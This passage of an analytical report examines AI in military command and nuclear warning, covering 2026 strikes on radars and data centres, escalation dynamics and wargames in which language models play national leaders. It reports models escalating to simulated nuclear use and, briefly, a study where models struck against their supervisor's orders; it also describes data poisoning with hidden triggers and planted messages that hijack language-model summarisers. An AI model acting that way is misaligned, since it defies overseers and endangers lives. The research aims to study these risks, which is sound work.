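| AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar, Qatar | First days of the war | Damage to at least one of three arrays |
| AN/TPY-2 missile defence radar, Jordan | First days of the war | Apparent destruction, which a US official confirmed |
| Building for an AN/TPY-2, Saudi Arabia | By 1 March | Smoke, but no proof that a radar was inside |
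| E-3 airborne radar aircraft, Saudi Arabia | 27 March | Damage that is probably beyond repair |

In April, The Aviationist (2026) republished photographs that show the damage in Qatar more closely. Most other evidence comes from satellite images. The extent of the damage is uncertain because one commercial company delayed its images of the region by two weeks and another released no images of American bases.

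The radar in Qatar cost $1.1 billion, and each attacking drone cost between $20,000 and $60,000, according to Military Times. Even if Iran had needed a hundred drones at the higher price to damage one array, it would have spent only $6 million. Counting damaged arrays can also understate the loss. An analyst told ABC News that the damage was to the radar's north-eastern face. Iran lies in that direction from Qatar, so losing that one face of three may have removed most of the radar's value for watching Iran, which it was bought to do.

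The radar in Jordan belonged to a battery of THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. Without that radar, the battery cannot search for targets or track them on its own. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told ABC News that losing one such radar leaves the defenders only "partially blinded", because other radars can pass on what they detect. But the battery then depends on data links, which Iran was also attacking.

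Nobody has shown publicly how much these losses helped Iranian missiles and drones get through. ABC News calculated from official figures that about 5% penetrated the United Arab Emirates' defences until 9 March, and 25% on 10 March. The Emirates then stopped publishing full figures. Two radars there had been visibly damaged on the first day, so if their loss caused the increase, the effect took more than a week to appear. A shortage of interceptors or a different mix of weapons could also explain the increase, and one day of data is very little evidence.

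Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Defense News that the strikes might also be shortening warning times. Shorter warning times would pressure crews to rely more on automatic fire just as they lose the sensors they need to check a target.

### Strikes on data centres

When an AI system runs in a distant data centre, an enemy can also attack the data centre. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payments were disrupted.

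Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, an Iranian drone attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. If independent accidents put each zone out of action one day in 1,000, two of the three would be out together on only about three days in a million. Iran disabled two in one morning because the zones were within reach of the same drones.

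The damage was also slow to repair. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed further attacks on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain in April (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026), and on Amazon in Bahrain again in July (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Both reports rest on Iranian statements. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* mentions a reported US or Israeli strike on a data centre in Tehran in March.

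The US military runs an unclassified version of the language model Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The strikes show that an enemy can disable large computing sites for months, but the military has not disclosed whether they affected its operations, so they are not evidence that a military decision system failed. A planning tool can move to a data centre in another country, but an air defence crew that needs an answer in forty seconds may not be able to wait for a connection to be restored.

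### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to a model's training data. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which testers should notice. A more careful attacker leaves its general performance intact and teaches it one mistake, such as ignoring any missile launcher with a certain pattern on its roof. Even on a test of 10,000 pictures, the poisoned model can score as well as a clean one if none of the pictures contains the pattern.

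AI models for nuclear warning may be especially exposed to false training data because they have few real examples to learn from. Ten false records would make up 5% of a collection of 200 missile launches, but only 0.001% of a collection of a million photographs. However, records of missile launches are usually secret and hard for an outsider to alter. Attackers can much more easily reach the public text and images that companies use to train commercial models. The Department of War wants to deploy these models within thirty days of release, which leaves little time to find a deliberately hidden flaw.

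Finding such flaws also takes knowledge that few people have. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that the builders of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A company's testers might not think to check how a model interprets a fuelling truck beside a missile, and an officer who knows why the truck matters might assume that the company has checked.

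### Inputs that a model misreads

An opponent can also alter the model's inputs without touching its training data. Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a picture, sometimes invisible to a person, can make an image-recognition program give a confident wrong answer. Hays lists such attacks and data poisoning among the dangers of putting AI into NC3, but he gives no figures for how often either succeeds, so it is hard to judge how large the danger is in practice.

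Laboratory success rates probably overstate how well an opponent could fool an AI model in the field. A researcher can often study the model and change individual pixels, whereas an opponent usually has to paint or cover the object itself, or use a decoy, and cannot control the angle, the weather or the camera. The opponent may not know which model the defender uses, and may never learn whether the trick worked. But a captured drone may contain a copy of the model, and a trick that works on one model sometimes works on another trained on similar data.

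Even a trick that usually fails can help an attacker who wants to provoke a response. Suppose a harmless truck with misleading paint has a 20% chance of looking like a missile launcher in any one picture, and a drone takes ten pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection is 89%, so a system that acts on the first detection will usually be fooled. If the system requires at least five detections out of ten, the chance of fooling it falls to about 3%. But the errors may not be independent, because paint that fools the model once may fool it again from the same angle. Pictures from another direction, or from a sensor that detects heat, are a better check than more pictures of the same kind.

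Decision-support systems that read text have a similar weakness. An opponent who expects an analyst to summarise intercepted messages with a language model can plant messages that exaggerate a threat, or that contain instructions the model may mistake for the analyst's own. A forged message can deceive a person too, but one planted message could affect every headquarters that uses the same model, and officers may take the agreement between the summaries as confirmation.

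### Defences and what they cost

American guidance calls for warning from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. To fool both, an attacker has to imitate the heat of a rocket and then create a radar echo in the right place some minutes later. However, waiting for the second sensor can take up to thirteen minutes in an ICBM attack.

The second sensor also has to cover the direction of the attack. Hays writes that closing south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia left the United States more exposed to missiles from the south. In 2021 China tested a weapon that could take such a route. A satellite might report an attack from the south when no radar is in position to confirm it.

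More satellites would make the space sensors harder to destroy. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, described the existing warning satellites as "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is adding many smaller ones in several orbits, so that losing a few matters less. But Hays asks how much weight a president should give to lower-quality data from satellites that lack the strict certification required for nuclear command. A government could use the uncertified satellites to decide where to look more closely and still require data from a certified sensor before it considers a launch, but the certified satellites would then remain valuable targets.

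Weapons also need to work when their links fail. A ship or battery with its own radar and copy of the software can keep defending itself after an enemy has cut it off. Its computers will usually be less powerful than those in a data centre, and its information will become increasingly out of date. The missile crew that shot down Flight 752 had lost contact with its headquarters and did not know that the aircraft was an airliner. An isolated unit should therefore be able to do less than a connected one. For example, it might fire only at objects heading directly for it, which protects the unit but may let an attacker fly past to another target.

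In what engineers call graceful degradation, a system that loses parts loses functions one at a time, in an order its designers have chosen. The THAAD battery in Jordan is a partial example, because it could still use tracks from other radars after its own radar was hit. A badly designed system would keep issuing recommendations at the same speed and with the same apparent confidence after losing half its sensors. Staff need to see what has been lost, and the system should prompt them to make more checks as its evidence gets worse.

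Reserve communications protect the delivery of orders. The E-6B aircraft can reach nuclear forces by satellite, by several kinds of ordinary radio, and by very low frequency radio, which it transmits through a long trailing wire and which penetrates seawater. These paths fail in different ways, so it is difficult to block them all at once. Very low frequency radio can carry a short coded order but not enough data for a picture of the battle. The aircraft also need airfields and tankers, and Iran attacked both in the 2026 war.

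People can take over from the software if they have practised without it. Crews that always rely on automatic tracking will be slow and make mistakes when they have to plot targets by hand. Regular manual drills take time away from other training, and they will not protect a ship whose gun has two seconds to react. They are more useful for missile warning and planning, where a slower answer may still arrive in time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative worries that AI could shorten decision times until people have to depend on it to keep up. In that case, crews could not use the manual fallback in practice, even if it remained in their plans.

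Finally, a military can use red-team tests, in which specialists try to jam, deceive or break into a system before an enemy does. Hays wants these tests to continue after the system enters service, and names companies' secrecy about their products and excessive military secrecy as obstacles. Even with full access, testers will miss some weaknesses. If a system has fifty and the testers have an 80% chance of finding each one, about ten will remain, and every software update may add more. Finding no weaknesses is less reassuring than it seems if the testers used only methods the designers had already thought of.

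### When redundancy creates new weaknesses

Critics of redundancy object that each extra link or computer gives an opponent another target. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of cutting any one communications link and a separate 10% chance of breaking into it. Using five independent links instead of one lowers the chance that the attacker cuts every link from 10% to one in 100,000, but raises the chance that the attacker breaks into at least one from 10% to 41%.

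Extra links can make the system safer or more dangerous, depending on what an intruder can do with one of them. If every order needs a valid code that the intruder does not have, a compromised link can delay or drop a real order but cannot create a false one, so five links are much better than one. If the intruder can use any of the five to inject a warning or an order that the rest of the system accepts, the backups make a false launch more likely. Designers should therefore add many ways to deliver a message while keeping the ways to authorise one to very few.

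Complexity can also cause harm without an intruder. Hays warns that layers of fail-safes, authentication steps and automatic signals can increase the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch under the stress of a crisis, because they interact in ways that people may not foresee. AI meant to help could make this worse. Hays expects that software could find a damaged link and reroute messages faster than people can, but he also lists the risk that rerouting could accidentally leave out an important decision-maker. That person may not realise that they are no longer receiving warning data.

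### Old equipment and new networks

Much of American NC3 dates from the Cold War. Its older, analogue parts are less exposed to some kinds of cyberattack because intruders cannot reach circuits that aren't connected to a network. But old equipment is hard to maintain, and isolation does not make it reliable. Hackers did not cause the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Digital networks can carry more data, route around damage and combine evidence that used to be held in separate systems. Before NORAD had the Pathfinder software, nobody there could see the whole picture. The merged picture makes it easier to notice a threat that appears only faintly on several sensors. But it also gives an intruder one place from which to alter what everyone sees, so the original data should remain available for comparison.

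Hays considers the connections between old and new parts especially vulnerable to malware, false signals and attacks that overload a system. An old computer may accept any correctly formatted message because its designers assumed that only trusted equipment could send one. That assumption is no longer safe once engineers connect the computer to a modern network. Modernisation is therefore a risky period for the United States, which has to defend the new network while still depending on equipment that was never meant to join it.

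Hays is right about many individual parts when he urges planners to "explicitly reject the false tradeoff between speed and survivability". A modern satellite link, for example, can be both faster and harder to jam than the one it replaces. But the system still faces a trade-off when it decides how much evidence is enough, because better links do not remove the need to wait for a second sensor.

A sensible compromise is to modernise most of the network and keep at least one simple, separate path for warning data and one for orders. The separate paths would be slow and would duplicate equipment that works well on most days, so they would be vulnerable to budget cuts. They would also have to stay separate, because if a contractor later connects the backup to the main network to make maintenance cheaper, an intruder may be able to reach both.

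## How fast automated responses can escalate a conflict

Most of the accidents and attacks described so far involved one automated system. When both sides have one, each system also reacts to the other, and a small clash can escalate before anyone in charge knows about it.

### Four ways a clash can grow

Two automated forces can exchange fire faster than people can intervene. Each may follow its own rules correctly, but nobody has tested how the two sets of rules interact. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, expects the first direct encounter between opposing military AI systems to happen in a real crisis, because no government will show a rival what its system can do. In exercises, armies have to guess at a rival's rules and cannot check whether they are right.

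Automated systems can also miss signals of restraint. A government that wants to stop a fight might fire at an empty field, or wait a day before replying. An experienced officer may recognise the gesture, but a program that counts incoming rockets records only another attack. If the program has already fired back, the other side's pause comes too late to matter.

A fast war can make leaders afraid of losing their command systems. A government that is losing headquarters and radio links every hour may use its most powerful weapons while it can still send the order, or let local officers decide whether to use them. Schelling described the same urge to strike first when missiles, rather than command posts, are at risk. Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so losing quickly need not destroy deterrence. This is much more reassuring for a country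 with submarines at sea and several ways to reach them than for one whose orders all pass through a few exposed buildings.

An attacker that hits a radar or satellite to win a conventional battle may also damage the other side's nuclear warning system.

These dangers need different remedies. A hotline between two capitals can clear up a misread signal, but it is too slow to stop an exchange of fire that lasts two minutes. Bunkers and airborne command posts make leaders less afraid of being cut off, but they don't slow the guns at the border.

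### One border incident, twice

Suppose countries A and B face each other across a disputed river, and both have automated their air defences and rocket batteries.

1. At the start, one of A's armed drones loses its satellite navigation signal and drifts across the river.
2. After 20 seconds, B's air defences shoot it down, because their rules cover any armed drone that crosses.
3. After 40 seconds, A's software registers an attack, locates the launcher and fires six rockets at it.
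4. After 55 seconds, B's radar has traced the rockets to their source, and B's software fires eighteen back before A's have landed.
5. After 80 seconds, A's software detects fire at several sites at once. Its rules treat this as the start of an offensive, so it strikes B's radars and a headquarters.
6. After two minutes, B's batteries lose contact with the headquarters. They have standing orders to fire independently if that happens, and they do.
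7. After four minutes, A's commanding general takes a phone call about a missing drone.

Only the drone's navigation failed. Both forces followed sensible-looking rules, and nobody on either side decided to start a war.

Now suppose both sides can still shoot down anything flying at them, but can fire across the river only after waiting ten minutes and having an officer check the evidence. B shoots down the drone as before. A's software finds the launcher and proposes firing six rockets at it, but holds fire. The officer looks at the drone's last navigation record and sees that the signal failed before the drone drifted. B does not fire again, so the officer cancels the strike, and A's only loss is the one drone.

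With only a delay, A's software would fire the same six rockets ten minutes later unless a general intervened first. If an officer had to approve the strike but there was no delay, they would have a few seconds to decide and would probably rely on whatever the screen showed.

Let *r* be the ratio of each volley's size to that of the volley it answers. The table shows how large the volleys become, as a multiple of the first, if people need five minutes to intervene.

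| Time between volleys | Replies in five minutes | Size of the last volley if *r* = 0.8 | If *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15 | 0.04 | 438 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

No border force has 438 times its first volley in reserve, so in practice the exchange would end when the launchers were empty or destroyed. A delay reduces the number of replies. A check can lower *r*, the size of each reply relative to the attack before it, because an officer can answer eighteen rockets with six, or with none. If *r* is below 1, faster machines end the fight sooner, so speed is dangerous only when the rules require each reply to be larger than the attack before it.

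One side can sometimes stop the volleys from growing. If B answers every volley with 1.5 times as many rockets, and A answers with 0.6 times as many, each round is 0.9 times as large as the last. In the border incident, A's pause alone would have been enough, because B's batteries had nothing to respond to until A fired. But A must write its rules without knowing B's, and a reply that A considers modest may cross a threshold in B's software.

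A could lose many of its launchers during the delay if the attack is real. Suppose B has begun an offensive and destroys a tenth of A's remaining launchers every minute. After two minutes A still has 81% of them, and after ten only 35%. A could safely pause for longer if its launchers moved after every shot or were well defended, so survivability matters in a border skirmish as well as in a nuclear crisis.

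### What the flash crash has in common with a war

People who worry about a "flash war" usually have the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 in mind. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9% on the day, and recovered most of its losses within minutes. In a joint report that September, the US securities and futures regulators traced the crash to an already nervous market and to one large investor, whose program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m.

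The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one fourteen-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the investor's program sell faster. The program's rule depended on high volume being a sign of plenty of buyers, which it no longer was.

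At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent.

Some of this does apply to weapons. Each program did roughly what its owner had asked, and the damage came from how the programs reacted to one another. The selling program also used a poor measure of what other traders were doing, as A's software did when it classified return fire at several sites as an offensive. People can try to deceive the programs in both settings. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market that day, although economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

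Most of the differences between financial markets and war make automated escalation more dangerous for armies. A falling price attracts buyers, who help stop the fall, whereas a rocket strike gives the victim a new reason to fight. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most absurd prices, but deaths in a conflict can't be reversed. Banks can also test their programs on years of trading between real competitors, while armies have no comparable record of battles between automated forces.

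The exchange could stop all buyers and sellers at once. No authority can do that to two hostile armies, so each can only halt its own weapons and hope that the other does the same. The nearest equivalent to a trading halt would be an advance agreement that, once the fighting passes a certain size, both sides stop firing across the border for a set time but keep intercepting weapons already in the air. Without an agreement, one side can still adopt the rule for its own forces, as A did with its ten-minute delay.

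Such a halt would have to last much longer than five seconds, because officers need time to find out what happened and reach someone on the other side. It also creates an incentive that traders do not have, because an attacker who knows the trigger can fire a heavy volley just before the halt begins and reload during it. The rule would therefore need exceptions, and each exception adds another condition the software could misjudge.

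### Sensors that serve two kinds of war

American early-warning satellites are mainly for detecting nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missiles. They warned US forces in Iraq in January 2020, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at their bases. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has a military reason to disable the satellites. Horowitz doubts that rapid conventional defeat would undermine nuclear deterrence, except where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional war could then put the nuclear system at risk.

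Leaders who lose a warning satellite may think the enemy is clearing the way for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker had a different aim. James Acton calls this problem entanglement. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems and nuclear command among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

The destruction of a radar is weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike when the radar also has a conventional use. Suppose that during a conventional war there is a 1% chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and that an enemy preparing one would attack the radar 90% of the time. If the radar also guides conventional defences, an enemy with no nuclear plans might still attack it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its destruction then raises the chance of a coming nuclear strike only to about 3%. If the radar has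 no conventional use, an enemy with no nuclear plans might attack it only 2% of the time, and its destruction raises the chance to about 31%.

Losing a shared radar should therefore alarm leaders less than losing one used only for nuclear warning, but it is much more likely to happen. It also leaves them with one fewer sensor to check the next report, and they may be too frightened to judge the risk by the formula. Separating nuclear sensors from conventional ones removes most of the enemy's reason to attack them. However, building two networks is very expensive, and an attack on the nuclear network would then be a strong sign of a coming nuclear strike.

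Fast targeting makes it easier to strike a radar with a nuclear role by mistake. Singer reports that US forces, with AI helping to sort targets, struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. In a similar campaign against a nuclear-armed country, software that ranked radars by their value to enemy air defences would put the most valuable ones near the top of the list, including any with a nuclear role unless someone had set it to exclude them. Intelligence officers may not know which radars have such a role.

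### A wargame with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes one of the few wargames about this kind of escalation. Human players represented countries in a future East Asian crisis involving the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea. Their forces included many uncrewed weapons, and the players could choose how much these weapons did without human approval.

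In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players had switched their forces to more autonomous settings to show that they were serious. That makes a threat more believable, but it removes the people who might recognise the other side's conciliatory gestures. RAND also concluded that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, because both sides know that an attack on them would put lives at risk.

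This was a single game, and RAND had to imagine how the automated forces would behave. It shows that experienced people can lose control of an exchange in this way, but not how often they would.

### Language models as national leaders

Later experiments replaced the human players with language models. Much of this work builds on a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight invented nations over fourteen simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more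 common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They ran a version of the same game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. They ran each version ten times and scored actions from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

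| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Added 50 words of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Told to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | −57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions over ten runs, and the version with the de-escalation instruction produced none in ten. This is encouraging, but ten runs without a nuclear action would not be surprising even if one run in five normally included one. All versions still led to some escalation by the fourteenth day.

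Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless instructions cause much of the escalation. But if fewer than 50 words of instructions can halve the escalation score, a different 50 words, perhaps written by a hurried officer, might raise it. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have received a low escalation score.

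### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 to 1,000, that the models could not see.

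Newspapers and commentators have widely repeated that the models went nuclear in 95% of the games, but Payne's work uses the figure in two ways. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for signals, such as putting nuclear forces on alert, which both sides sent in 20 of the 21 games. The same article quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons, mostly on military targets. Both figures are shares of games, although Singer's statement that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" sounds like a share of all their decisions.

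The figure for nuclear use may also be too high. A limited nuclear strike scores 450 on Payne's scale, while a threat to destroy the enemy's cities scores 850, so a model that made the threat without using a nuclear weapon would seem to have passed the level of nuclear use. Payne mentions three such threats. If they came in three games without a nuclear strike, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

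Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Reached 450 (limited nuclear strike) or higher | Reached 850 (threat to cities) or higher | Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through random accidents built into the game. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen several limited strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

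Threats seldom led the opponent to de-escalate. The opponent lowered its own escalation level after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, about 7% of all actions.

The game's rules partly explain these results. Whichever side chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. The score included no penalty for civilian deaths. The instructions also included a warning that backing down would lose allies or invite new challenges. A model that refused to make concessions may therefore have been following a winning strategy. But real leaders can also believe that any concession will ruin them, so the results are still some evidence of how models reason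 once they accept that belief.

### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games with a deadline than in those without one. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, though half ended well before then because one side had won outright.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
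|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without a deadline, even as its opponents took territory, but it crossed the threshold of nuclear use in every game that had one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its opponents had come to expect restraint and did not predict the change.

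On average, Claude and Gemini barely changed under deadlines, so the deadline effect comes largely from one model. Even for that model, Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, the leader's government was threatened with overthrow.

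The deadlines also did not limit thinking time, since a model could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first. The results therefore don't show how a president with eight minutes to decide would act, but they are relevant to a leader who believes that a chance is about to disappear for good. A leader whose missiles would be destroyed in their silos faces that kind of deadline, which can be removed by having missiles that can survive an attack.

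### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. It put 151 short scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered the models five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

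The models chose one of the two nuclear options, threat or use, in 8 to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Almost all of these answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This result is hard to compare with Payne's tournament, although it looks much calmer. Small risks add up over a long game. If each side makes twenty choices, with a 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each one, the chance that at least one side uses a nuclear weapon is 54%. Payne's models also played for a score against an opponent that was escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions with no consequences.

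All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could be advised to make a nuclear threat when a second attempt would have produced a different recommendation. Lowering the temperature, as Elbaum and Panter did, would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

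The country a model was advising mattered more than the wording. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising the idea of a strategic nuclear strike, significantly increased the share of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by between four and eight percentage points. One of the three was GPT-5.2, whose share rose by about four points. Its behavior changed far more in Payne's games, which suggests that the scoring and the fixed end of the game contributed to that change, and not only the frightening words.

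### How far the experiments reach

In all these experiments the models played national leaders or recommended what a leader should do. None of them had to detect a missile, identify an aircraft or control a battery, so we cannot use the results to predict how the two forces at the river would behave. The experiments also did not include human leaders who received a model's advice and decided whether to follow it. The more realistic danger is that a leader would follow bad advice, because automation bias could make it persuasive, though a sensible adviser might reject it.

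People might also do badly in these games. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human players the same task. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that simulated a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. In it, models could be more aggressive than national security experts. This comparison is more useful than a model's score alone, but it involved older models.

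A more detailed scenario may also produce different behaviour. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, then simulated crises over Taiwan and elsewhere hundreds of times. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a country was about to lose a regional war, and their use usually stayed limited. The article gives no figures for how often either happened.

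Models released since these tests may behave differently, but more capable models are not necessarily less likely to escalate. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of twelve models in which better reasoning did not reduce dangerous choices, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A military that wants to use a model as an adviser would have to test that version with the military's own instructions and documents, and repeat the tests after every update.

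### Why AI might make leaders more careful

Horowitz, by contrast, argues that many warnings about AI and escalation assume governments will behave foolishly, although leaders generally want to keep control over whether a conflict grows. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption in the American military. If leaders know that their AI systems might fail in strange ways, they may keep those systems away from the most dangerous decisions and hesitate to start a fight that depends on them.

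In the experiments on automated threats, British MPs were somewhat less willing to defy a machine than to defy a human leader, which fits the idea that uncertainty can make governments cautious. But their caution would have helped the side making the threat. Uncertainty can also push a government to act sooner if it suspects that a rival's AI is better than its own and will soon improve further. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether waiting looks safe to the government.

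The war with Iran offers only a little reassurance that fast combat need not escalate. Singer cites a military analysis that called the hunt for Iranian missiles and drones a "90-second war" repeated over several months, as Iranian crews brought out hidden weapons and American drones tried to destroy them before the crews could fire. These cycles did not lead to nuclear use, but Iran has no nuclear weapons and both sides had already decided to fight, so the case is weak evidence about a first clash between two nuclear powers.

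Horowitz and others hope that faster detection will provide extra minutes in a crisis. Better information can also calm a crisis. For example, software that searches thousands of satellite images might show that a rival's tanks are still in their barracks. Singer is more worried about the false information that AI can produce, and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online.

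In the border incident, the drone's navigation record held the information that could have prevented a war, and it was available within seconds. When both forces fired automatically, A's rockets were in flight before anyone had opened the record.

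## Rules and designs that protect time for the decision

In the second version of the border incident, A's software found the launcher within seconds, and an officer then had ten minutes to check the evidence before anyone could fire. Many proposals for safer military AI would extend this approach to the whole system. Engineers would make detection, checking and transmission as fast as they can, and rules would give a person enough time to think before choosing to use force.

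### Dividing the system by function

Sending warnings and carrying out orders faster both leave more time for the decision. If a satellite report reaches every command post in one second instead of thirty, staff have 29 more seconds to look for a mistake. If missile crews can carry out an order in seven minutes instead of eighteen, the president can decide eleven minutes later without losing the missiles.

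People can easily act sooner and use up the extra minutes, so a rule has to reserve them for the decision. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that designers should slow a system down where people make high-stakes judgements. For example, staff might have to give a second sensor time to detect the missiles before asking the president about a launch. The software could also show each sensor's report before its own recommendation, so that people form a view first.

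The right pause varies greatly from one job to another.

| Job | Time available | Can people undo the response? | Cost of waiting | Cost of a mistake | Sensible design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile close to a ship | 2 to 40 seconds | No | Possibly the ship | Wasted ammunition, or a friendly aircraft | Automatic fire, which the crew switches on beforehand |
| Answering a cyberattack | Seconds to block it, days to find the culprit | A block, within minutes; a counterattack, often not | Spreading damage until the block works, usually little afterwards | A short outage, or an attack on the wrong country | Software blocks, people decide on a counterattack |
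| Conventional counterstrike | Minutes to days | No | Launchers lost during the wait | An unnecessary war | A pause and an officer's check |
| Nuclear launch | At most about 21 minutes for exposed missiles, days for submarines | No | The exposed missiles, or little if the force survives | Nuclear war | A human decision that does not have to come before the first explosion |

The design should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether preparation can make waiting safer, as well as on how much time there is. A ship's gun crew and a president facing a submarine missile may both have almost no time to decide, but only the gun should fire automatically. The gun's mistakes do far less harm, and its crew has no easy way to make the ship survive a hit, whereas a government can make waiting less dangerous by putting missiles at sea years in advance. A ship's long-range interceptors belong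 closer to the counterstrike row because they can hit an airliner.

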